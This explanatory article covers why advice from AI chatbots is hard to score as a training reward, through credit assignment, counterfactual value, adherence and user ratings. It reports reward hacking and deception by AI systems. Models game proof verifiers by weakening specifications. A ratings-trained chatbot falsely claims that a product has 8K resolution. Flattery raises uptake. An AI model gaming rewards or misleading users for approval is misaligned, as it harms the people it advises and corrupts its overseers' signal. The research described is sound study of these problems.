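# Why AI advice is hard to reward when its value depends on what people do with it

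## What does it take to reward a piece of advice?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A scoring procedure gives the system's behaviour a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. Developers use it to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, better at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer within seconds. Advice is harder to score because its quality can't be judged from the reply alone. When someone asks a chatbot whether a symptom needs a doctor, whether the advice was good depends on what the person does next, how things turn out, perhaps months later, and what would have happened if the chatbot had said nothing.

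### How a reward changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the textbook setup as a loop in which an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the largest total reward over time, which may mean giving up reward now. Bista's example is a drone that provides network coverage from the air. When its battery is low, the drone gets more reward in the next minute by staying over its users, but more over the whole mission by leaving to recharge.

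For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of one. A common training procedure samples several answers to the same question, scores each, and compares every score with the group's average. Bista gives an example in which four answers score 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.625. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives roughly +0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and +0.9. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the two answers that scored 1 more probable and the tokens in the other two less probable, especially those in the answer that scored 0.

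Training a model with scores takes little information. Nobody has to show it a correct answer or point out where a wrong one fails. But the scores do have to rank the answers correctly on average, and there have to be many of them. The model learns from the differences between scores, so if all the answers to a question get the same score, it learns nothing from that question.

### Credit assignment

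The procedure is crude in that it applies a single final score to every token in the answer. If a 200-token solution reaches the wrong result, the score doesn't show which step failed. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each earlier step contributed to the result.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, posed the problem of assigning credit in 1961, with games such as chess in mind. The program clearly wins or loses, but many decisions contribute to the result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) quotes his observation that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit for a win works only when the decisions are largely independent of one another. Minsky's example of what can go wrong was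 a system that generated small programs at random and credited every instruction whenever the whole program worked. On very simple problems, it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have.

Suppose a chess program blunders on move 12, its opponent fails to notice, and the program wins on move 40. Rewarding the win also rewards the blunder. Playing enough games corrects this, because the blunder loses more often than it wins. The program can play itself as many times as its developers can pay for, always from the same starting position and under the same rules.

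Pignatelli and colleagues define the general problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a limited amount of experience. They point out that feedback in most real decisions is late, noisy and contains little information about causes, so it is hard to tell a lucky result from a well-judged one. They add that as environments become more complex, each action accounts for less of what happens. Both difficulties are worse for an adviser, because someone else takes the action that affects the outcome.

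### Rewards that a computer can check

In some fields an automatic check supplies the reward, which is usually called a verifiable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, program code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games. For code the check can be simple. Bista's teaching example runs the model's program against a set of tests, stops after three seconds, and gives a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

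A proof covers every input a program might meet, while tests cover only some. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write a program together with a proof that it satisfies its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. For programs in the language Dafny, each check was limited to 30 seconds. One training step for the largest model scored 128 to 256 attempts, eight at each of 16 to 32 tasks, and took about an hour. Most of that hour went on generating the attempts and updating the model, not on checking. On programming tasks that the model had not trained on, the share it completed with a verified program rose from 66.1% to 93.5%.

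A good part of that gain came from finer scoring. A proof consists of separate obligations, and Ma and colleagues gave each attempt partial credit for the share it met. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no signal. Checkers can also help with credit assignment. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method in which the proof checker Lean supplies a reward for each step of a proof as well as for the whole.

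Even here, a model can game the reward by weakening the specification or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. Ma and colleagues had to add an audit that overrules the verifier in such cases.

All of this depends on being able to reach a verdict from the text alone. A valid proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it, and a program that meets its specification does so even if its user is careless. Bista counts legal reasoning and medical triage among the tasks that are hard to reward, because they mix checkable correctness with judgment. Advice has a further difficulty, because its result depends on facts that don't exist until after the conversation ends. Even a judge who assessed every sentence of the conversation perfectly would lack those facts.

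### From the advice to the result

Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a cough that has lasted five weeks, and the chatbot urges them to see a doctor. The trainer, whoever has to assign a reward to this exchange, has only the transcript. The advice can affect the person's health through a chain of events, but the transcript doesn't fully record any of them.

A chatbot can base its advice only on what the person typed. Someone asking about their health may leave out that they smoke, or that a doctor listened to their chest last week. The trainer is missing the same facts, and so cannot tell sound advice from advice that only looks sound because of what was left out.

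**What the adviser says.** This is the only link recorded in full, but the record doesn't show how the person understood the advice. "See someone soon" means tomorrow to one reader and after the holidays to another.

**Uptake** is whether, and how far, the person acts on the advice. The transcript ends too early to show this. Some people who write "thanks, I'll book something" never do, and some who argue with the chatbot follow its advice the next morning.

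**Action.** People carry out advice with varying skill. A patient advised to see a doctor about a cough may forget to mention how long it has lasted. If the visit does not help, the trainer cannot tell whether the advice was bad or the patient followed it badly.

The outcome depends partly on circumstances that neither the adviser nor the person controls. The nearest appointment may be six weeks away, the doctor may miss something, or the cough may clear up by itself. Without a record of these circumstances, the trainer will credit or blame the advice for results that were due to luck.

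The outcome of a piece of advice may take months to appear. There are ways to handle the delay, but often nobody reports the outcome at all. A person who has recovered has little reason to return to the chat and mention it. Research on advice commonly doesn't measure outcomes either. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) compares AI and human replies to people seeking advice online about their well-being. It measured how good the replies seemed to raters, and left later behaviour and well-being for future trials.

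Advice can look good in a transcript and still have no detectable effect on what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Judging by the conversations, the chatbot was much the better adviser. It offered more facts and gave reasons more often, and participants rated it more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by around nine-tenths of a standard deviation on each measure. Yet average donations were £25.8 after talking to the chatbot, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice, and the differences were within what chance could produce.

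There is no correct amount to give to charity, so the experiment measured whether advice changed how much people gave, not whether it did them any good. It was also too small to rule out a shift of a few pounds. Still, a trainer with only the transcripts and ratings would have rewarded the chatbot much more than the human advisers, even though the experiment found no corresponding difference in what people did.

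### What advice is worth

That experiment is informative because it included a group without advice. To judge the chatbot's influence from the £25.8 figure, we need to know what people would have given anyway.

Statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For each person, imagine two results: Y(advice), what happens if they get the advice, and Y(no advice), what happens if they do not. Both are well-defined questions about the same person, but only one of them ever gets an answer, since nobody can both receive the advice and not receive it. The missing one is the counterfactual. The value of the advice is the difference between the two averages:

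E[Y(advice)] − E[Y(no advice)]

where E stands for the expected, or average, result across the people concerned. In the donation experiment the estimate is £25.8 − £30.4, or −£4.6, for the chatbot and −£2.1 for the human advisers, neither of them distinguishable from zero.

An invented example with round numbers shows how this differs from more tempting measures. Suppose that seeing a doctor cuts the risk of some bad outcome from 10% to 4%. Without advice, 40% of people go. With advice, 70% go. For every 1,000 people:

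| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | 400 | 700 |
| Bad outcomes among them (4%) | 16 | 28 |
| Do not see a doctor | 600 | 300 |
| Bad outcomes among them (10%) | 60 | 30 |
| All bad outcomes | 76 | 58 |

The advice lowers the bad-outcome rate from 7.6% to 5.8%, a drop of 1.8 percentage points. The rate is 6 points lower for people who go to the doctor than for people who don't, but the advice changes what only 300 of the 1,000 people do. Another 400 would have gone anyway, and the other 300 stay at home regardless. The advice therefore gets credit for three-tenths of the 6 points, which is 1.8.

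Suppose these results were used as a training reward, with 1 for every conversation that ends well and 0 for every one that ends badly. Out of 1,000 conversations with the advice, 942 would earn the reward, though 924 of those people would have been fine without any advice. Of the 58 that earn nothing, 28 involve people who saw a doctor as the chatbot recommended. A single reward is therefore almost no evidence of whether the advice was good. The 1.8-point difference appears only in averages over many people, compared with a group that didn't get the advice, which random assignment can provide. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7.6% and 5.8% at the 5% significance level requires about 3,000 people with the advice and another 3,000 without. All of them are needed to assess one piece of advice, whereas Ma and colleagues could score well over a hundred attempts in an hour.

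The example also assumed that seeing the doctor causes the 6-point difference. With real records, that is a large assumption, because people choose whether to go. Suppose visits have no effect, and the population consists of healthy people, with a 2% risk of the bad outcome, and frail people, with a 12% risk. If four-fifths of those who go are healthy and four-fifths of those who stay home are frail, the rates are 4% for those who go and 10% for those who stay home. These are the same figures as before, but advice to see the doctor would be worth nothing. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here prior health, affects both what people do and how they fare. Confounding can also make doctors look less useful than they are, if the sickest people are the most likely to go.

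Fang and colleagues assigned chatbot users to different modes of interaction and types of conversation for four weeks. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. The association alone cannot show which explanation is right. A training reward that penalised long use because of this association might lower a chatbot's score for attracting people in difficulty.

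Because of these difficulties, developers usually reward a proxy, a measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. In the doctor example, a proxy could be the user's rating of the conversation, a stated intention to go, or a booked appointment. A booking is by far the best of these because it captures uptake, but converting bookings into health benefits still depends on the 6-point figure being right. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) uses a different proxy in experiments on Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. A model uses each finished dialogue to predict the probability that the user will return. People may return because the chatbot helps them or because they have grown dependent on it, and someone whose trouble has passed may stop writing. The experiments therefore combine predicted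 return with signals about the user's welfare, which limit how training can increase the return rate.

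## Does good advice depend on who will follow it?

In the invented doctor example, a visit helped everyone who went by the same amount. The effect of real advice usually varies, because people differ in which suggestions they follow and how well they carry them out. The same adviser can therefore help one person and harm another.

### One adviser, two results

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from poultry farms to internet cafés. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners free use of a WhatsApp adviser powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Owners rarely use such guides, so the links served as a placebo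 to ensure that the mere offer of help could not explain a difference between the groups.

The adviser had instructions to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions and to avoid costly or high-tech ones. The researchers warned users that the adviser could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

The researchers surveyed the owners four times over the next two months about their revenue and profits, and combined the answers into one index. They could not detect an average effect. In the 2024 working paper, the estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. They had also planned to compare businesses that started above and below the median. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half did nearly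 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better.

The harm is better established than the benefit. In the online appendix, Otis and colleagues correct for testing several effects at once. The corrected p-value is 0.02 for the weaker half's loss and 0.09 for the stronger half's gain. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect. Both results are based on owners' survey answers rather than audited accounts.

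Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions or got better answers. Weaker performers sent 18.7 messages on average and stronger ones 15.5, and the median owner who used the adviser got 15 suggestions in both groups. The researchers also trained a classifier to guess whether an owner was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49.2% of the time when given the owner's questions and 48.2% when given the adviser's replies, while always naming the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. The test could have missed a modest difference, but the transcripts were a poor guide to the results, as in the donation experiment.

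The two groups of owners differed in what they did next. Among weaker performers, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and access to the adviser raised this by about 12 percentage points. Stronger performers with the adviser more often described changes specific to their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, which the researchers wrote for managers, attributes the difference to the stronger owners' better judgment about which suggestions suited their business, since both groups received a mix of generic and tailored ones.

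This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the split itself. Otis and colleagues call their text analysis exploratory because they looked for a cause after seeing the result. None of the seven mechanisms they had planned to test, such as better time management or more use of technology, held up after correction. The explanation also fits awkwardly with the fact that 55% of stronger performers without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, since the adviser only brought the weaker group up to about that rate. If price cuts hurt the weaker businesses, they must have suited those businesses less, or the owners must have carried them out badly. The experiment can't settle this because it randomised access to the adviser, not the individual suggestions.

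A reward equal to the average change in profit would have been near zero here and hidden both effects. Scoring weaker and stronger owners separately would show that something was going wrong for the weaker half, but not how to fix it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that adding human coaches may help fill the gap. An AI could also tailor its advice to how the person is likely to use it, but that requires a model of how the advice and the person's use of it together affect the result.

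### When the best decision is not the best advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, provide such a model. It starts with a person's usual policy, meaning what they do in each situation without advice, and a policy that an adviser recommends. A number θ (theta) between 0 and 1 measures uptake, which the paper calls adherence. The person's actual behaviour, the effective policy, is then a mixture:

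effective policy = θ · (advised policy) + (1 − θ) · (usual policy)

If θ is 0.8, the person has an 80% chance of taking the advised action at each step and otherwise falls back on habit. The adviser should recommend the actions that lead to the best results given this mix of advice and habit. These can differ from the actions that would be best if the person always followed the advice.

An invented two-step case shows why. Treatment A is worth 10 if the patient also follows later advice, such as to have regular blood tests, and −10 if they don't. Treatment B is worth 4 either way. Without advice, the patient would choose B, and if they started A, they would skip the tests.

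Once the patient has started A, it is worth 10θ − 10(1 − θ), or 20θ − 10. This exceeds 4 only when θ is above 0.7. The patient may also ignore the first piece of advice and choose B anyway, which pulls the result towards 4 but doesn't move the threshold:

| θ | Value of A once started | Expected result of advising A | Expected result of advising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −6 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
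| 0.7 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7.6 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10.0 | 4 |

A is the best decision, since a patient who does everything right gets 10 from it. But for a patient who follows half of what they hear, A is bad advice, worse than saying nothing. The expected result is lowest, about 1.6, when the patient follows 35% of the advice (θ = 0.35). Someone who ignores nearly everything is fairly safe, because they never start A. Whether an adviser ought to allow for failings it can foresee is a moral question, which the arithmetic doesn't settle.

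Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that advice that would be ideal if always followed can do worse than usual practice at any level of uptake short of perfect. They liken one of their examples to a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. In that example, the ideal advice for a perfectly obedient doctor does worse than usual practice unless the doctor follows it more than 95% of the time. They can make the loss as large as they like by giving later results more weight. Advice that takes into account how often the person will follow it never does worse than usual practice, because the adviser can always recommend what the person would have done anyway.

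The benefit of adjusting advice for uptake depends heavily on the person's habits. In a simulation of a machine whose operator never repairs it unprompted, the ideal repair schedule remains the best advice as long as θ, the level of uptake, is at least 0.88. Below that, recommending it can reduce the return by up to 13% compared with adjusted advice. In a simplified model of drug dosing, ignoring uptake reduces the return by up to 6.5% when the usual practice is a low dose, and by almost nothing when it is a high dose.

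This problem doesn't arise when there is only one decision. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and the person usually chooses B. Advising A has an expected value of 10θ + 4(1 − θ), which is more than 4 for any θ above zero. If people rarely follow the advice, the benefit is smaller, but the best advice stays the same, because a person who ignores advice gets the same outcome whatever it was. With two steps, the first piece of advice can lead someone into a situation where their own habits do harm.

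That result assumes the same θ for all advice. Suppose 20% of people would follow a demanding exercise plan worth 10, and 80% would follow a walking plan worth 4. Recommending the walking plan then brings 3.2 on average, while recommending the exercise plan brings 2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to let θ vary with the situation and the action, since people may be more willing to accept advice close to what they already do. This version fits the Kenyan results better, because the owners chose among many suggestions and a single θ for each owner would not explain which ones they picked.

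### Learning how much people follow

To use the model, an adviser needs an estimate of θ. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) uses the simplest one, the share of recommendations the person has followed so far. If someone has followed 7 of 10 recommendations and follows the next, the estimate rises from 0.70 to 8/11, or about 0.73. The adviser updates its recommendations as the estimate changes.

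It is hard to measure how often people follow advice, because the system has to distinguish following the advice from doing what one would have done anyway. Faros and colleagues assume that the system already has the person's usual policy, and that this policy always gives the same action in the same situation. Even then, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, the system learns nothing about uptake when the advice matches what the person usually does. For example, a patient who had already decided to see a doctor will appear to have followed advice to see one. A chatbot usually can't measure uptake at all, because its record ends with the conversation. Uptake may also change with the person's trust in the adviser.

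A rough lower bound on θ can be enough to choose the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when θ lies somewhere in a range, the adviser gets the best guaranteed result by planning for the lowest value. If the patient's θ could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9, the adviser should recommend B, which brings a certain 4, because A would bring only 2.8 at the low end. A would bring 7.6 at the high end, so the cautious choice gives up 3.6 if the patient turns out to be that reliable.

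*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates a separate θ, the probability that people follow the advice, for each piece of advice in each situation. One of its algorithms starts by assuming that people will follow everything, and lowers its estimates when they don't. Higher uptake can never reduce the best achievable result, so this optimistic start leads the algorithm to try the advice that would be most valuable if people took it, which tests whether they do.

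Chen and colleagues also let the adviser stay silent. A second algorithm subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each piece of advice. They prove that the best policy under this penalty speaks only when advising now, and advising well from then on, would improve on staying silent for the rest of the task by at least the penalty. The adviser should therefore stay silent when the person already does well or would probably ignore the advice.

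The method was tested on a simple video game in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. The players were simulated and set to follow most advice 90% of the time, but the most abrupt move only 70% of the time. One type chased stars and the other avoided walls. The adviser mostly left the star-chaser alone in the stretch with many stars and almost no walls, and mostly left the cautious player alone in the stretch with many walls and few stars. So the method works when people behave as the model assumes.

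Experiments with people give a reason not to put too much weight on whether they will follow advice. For *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri built a game in which participants run a kitchen by assigning tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. Their algorithm compares people's past moves with the best possible play and chooses the one-line tip that would help most if people followed it. It doesn't try to predict whether they will, because the researchers considered that too hard to know in advance.

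In the harder version of the game, with 1,011 participants, the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip was then "Server should cook twice". This looked wrong because the server cooks very slowly, and the participants had just learned never to let the server cook. Earlier players had suggested a milder tip, that the server should cook once. More people followed the milder tip, but it was incorrect, and those who saw the algorithm's tip finished faster. In the last round, 19% of those who saw the algorithm's tip played perfectly, compared with less than 1% in every other group, including the one that got no tip.

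An adviser that chose a tip only by how many people would follow it would have given the worse one. But the participants played four rounds with the tip in front of them and could see its effect each time, and more of them complied as they gained experience. Someone deciding what to do about a five-week cough has no practice rounds in which to see whether the advice works.

### When people are right to overrule the advice

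The formula counts every refusal as a failure to follow, even though many refusals have good reasons. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven recommendation tool. They did so 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8% on average. Overriding lowered profitability for products in decline but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. A likely explanation is that the tool had little sales history for the newer products, so the merchants had information that it lacked.

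Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which box size to use. The algorithm didn't account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than it recommended. Other workers switched to larger boxes, perhaps because these are easier to pack. Overriding the recommendation could therefore save material or waste it. Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations were more than 50% likely to be overridden and changed them. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this cut overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

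This makes uptake a poor reward on its own. It would penalise a recommendation that a worker rightly improved on, and rewarding an adviser for persuading people can cause other problems. Overrides are more useful as information. If several workers choose smaller boxes than the algorithm recommends, that suggests it has left something out. The adherence model can also represent cases where a person and an adviser do better together than either would alone, although only if neither was already making the best decisions.

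Some refusals do come from prejudice against machines. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for a general preference for relying on people instead of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues first documented it in 2015, and later reduced it by giving people some control over the algorithm's output. But people underuse human advice too. According to Soll, Palley and Rader's (2022) summary of the research, people often give too little weight to advice on an estimate, and would be more accurate if they gave it more. In the kitchen game, nobody knew whether a tip came from a person or an algorithm, so differences in how often people followed the tips must have come from the tips themselves.

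Rejecting advice can also keep a person from learning that it was right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on decisions such as whether to take a biopsy, where the doctor learns the result only by acting. Even a perfectly rational doctor may keep overruling an accurate machine forever, because the doctor never tests the cases that would prove it right.

### Advice that teaches and advice that doesn't

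The adherence models above treat the person's usual policy as fixed. But advice can change that policy, either by teaching the person something or by sparing them practice they would have learned from. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri study this trade-off in *Precise or Broad?* by comparing two kinds of advice. An inventory manager could get a precise instruction, such as ordering up to 120 units, or a broad rule, such as holding more stock when running out costs more than having some left over.

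In Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's model, precise advice is easier to follow, but people gain more from thinking about broad advice. People who get broad advice therefore put in more effort, and what they learn can help them later on a different task. With the paper's illustrative values, people choose the best action 50.5% of the time with precise advice and 48% with broad advice. If they then face a new task without advice, halfway between identical and unrelated to the first, those who had precise advice choose the best action 34.2% of the time, compared with 37.4% for those who had broad advice. People who had precise advice still do better if the new task is nearly identical, and the earlier advice makes no difference if it is completely unrelated.

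In two online experiments, participants planned when and how much to charge an electric car along a route, and the results agreed with the model. Precise numerical advice improved performance most while it was available, but broad advice could leave people performing better after the advice was removed, particularly when the new conditions differed substantially, but not completely, from the old ones.

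A reward that covers only the advised decision would favour the precise advice, even if people became steadily less able to manage without it. To detect this decline, a trainer would have to test people later, on a changed task and without the adviser. The kitchen game offers some hope that the two aims needn't conflict. Its tips were precise and improved performance immediately, yet Bastani and colleagues found that participants also worked out strategies the tips hadn't mentioned.

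## Can the person advised say whether the advice was good?

The easiest way to find out whether advice helped is to ask the person who got it. Chatbot companies already do this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and they can turn the ratings into a training reward. The person also knows what they did next and how it went, which the transcript leaves out. But most ratings come at the end of the conversation, before the person has acted on the advice.

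### How opinions become a reward

Developers rarely have enough human ratings to score every answer during training, so they train a second model to predict the ratings. In the usual method, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The second model, called a reward model or preference model, gives each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until they fit people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula:

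P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance and a two-point lead to 88%. The reward model then replaces the raters, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

When people rate advice at the end of a conversation, they are predicting how much it will help them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the benefit they expect, given what they believe at that point, the foresight value. The adviser has just supplied many of those beliefs, so it can raise its reward either by improving the person's prospects or by making those prospects sound better than they are.

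People had trouble rating advice long before chatbots. ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, had analysts grade retirement advice given to real clients. They judged 39% of it poor, 58% adequate and 3% good. According to InvestSMART, 86% of the 64 clients thought their advice was good, and about 81% trusted it "a lot". Nobody yet knew how the retirements would turn out, so the analysts' grades don't measure outcomes either. But the clients' satisfaction was clearly a poor guide to the technical quality of the advice.

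### What people did after talking to GPT-4o

In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, researchers followed up with people after they had had time to act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to nine conditions, each a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In eight of these, participants discussed a problem in their health, career or relationships. The eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific or general advice, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the participant. In the control condition, participants chatted about their hobbies.

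Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby condition, where the chatbot had also made suggestions. Access to personal information raised the share who said they followed it from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two settings made no detectable difference. More than 60% of participants said they had followed advice even when the stakes were high.

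Luettgau and colleagues found that the advice had no detectable lasting effect on well-being compared with the hobby chat. They combined questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety and sleep into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04).

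A trainer who looked only at the people who got personal advice would have come to a happier conclusion. Those who followed it rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and their well-being had improved more. But the same was true in the hobby group:

| Followers compared with non-followers | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of whether the advice made them feel better | +1.00 | +0.98 |
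| Change in well-being at follow-up | +0.11 | +0.17 |

If advice on personal problems were especially helpful, the gap should have been larger among people who got it. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. Some participants may also have thought the researchers expected them to follow the advice and feel better, and so said they had. The trial relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice, which nobody checked.

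The trial doesn't rule out the possibility that following any chatbot's suggestions, even about a hobby, does people good. If following caused the whole of both well-being gaps, the average gain would be about 0.08 in the advice group (75.6% of 0.11) and about 0.10 in the hobby group (59.5% of 0.17). The advice group would end up about 0.02 lower, as the researchers found. To rule this out, they would have needed a group that didn't talk to a chatbot.

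In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The conversations made people lonelier and less satisfied with their lives. Yet participants found them pleasant, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), which gives the sample size as 12,365. Many of these conversations may not have involved advice, but the experiment shows that people can enjoy conversations even when having them regularly makes them worse off.

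In the UK trial, people's intention to follow the advice, as stated at the end of the conversation, predicted whether they later said they had followed it. Their ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction. Intention is therefore a reasonable proxy for uptake, but rewarding it risks encouraging flattery. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more.

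### Rating the advice after seeing the result

Liang and colleagues tried to fix the forecast by giving raters something to look back on. They define a second quantity, the hindsight value, which uses the same measure of benefit but takes the prediction from somewhere else:

foresight value = expected benefit, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what a separate world model predicts

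In the method Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A language model then acts as a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, and produces the result of that decision. The rater judges the service only after that.

The main test was an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers the cheapest one that has it. There are three options. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer has to ask. Liang and colleagues scored each customer's true benefit, or utility, as follows:

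- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid

In one example, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Buying C would score 1, and buying A would score 0.77. Television B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K and was the most affordable choice, and the customer bought it.

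As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. One chatbot, based on Meta's Llama 2, ended up with mostly 5-out-of-5 ratings and an average utility of −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1, at least 71% of its customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed. When raters learned whether the purchase was suitable before giving their rating, the same training produced an average utility of +0.18, but the average rating fell from about 4.9 to 3.8.

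These customers and raters were language models, so Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, using chatbots based on Llama 3. Each participant got a shopping requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
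|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

A trainer could have learned almost nothing from the first row about which chatbot was better. But among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, higher immediate ratings went with higher utility, whereas Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other chatbot. A likely reason is that a customer's impression is somewhat informative about the quality of the advice as long as nobody has trained the adviser to improve that impression.

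Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight makes ratings more accurate. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If raters see N steps of results, the results they haven't seen can change the comparison between two advisers by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, that limit is 9 when N is 0 and about 0.05 when N is 50. The proof assumes that raters can compare two sequences of results from the same starting point, which is possible in a simulation, but a real customer sees only one.

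### Is the simulated result independent of the advice?

The method depends on keeping the world model's prediction independent of what the chatbot said. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that the chatbot's claims about television B can't affect the prediction. They argue that even an inaccurate world model gives the chatbot no incentive to distort the facts, because the world model's errors don't depend on the chatbot's words. When they tested this by using the chatbot's own, smaller model as the world model, utility was still positive, at 0.12.

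That argument is sound for claims about a product, but the adviser can still influence which action the world model evaluates. Suppose a world model overestimates how well people do when they quit their jobs to start a business. The conversation isn't part of the model's input, but an adviser still earns more reward by persuading people to quit. Training would then reinforce advice that exploits this error, even if the adviser says nothing false.

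Leaving out the conversation is also much easier in a shop than in most other settings. The buyer has no effect on whether a television has 8K resolution, but the success of a career change depends on the person's savings, skills and family, which the chatbot may know about only from the conversation. Without these details, the world model predicts the result for an average person, but to get them it has to rely on a conversation that the adviser helped to shape, for example through its questions. Advice can also change what the person wants, but the definition of hindsight value treats their preferences as fixed.

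Even a correct prediction may not show the rater that another option was better. In a case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. On delivery, they would have found that the racks were adjustable, as promised, but not that they had paid $180 too much. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that gave raters the full information, including about the other products. It brought satisfaction and utility closer together, but that information often doesn't exist outside a simulation.

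### When users' approval is the reward

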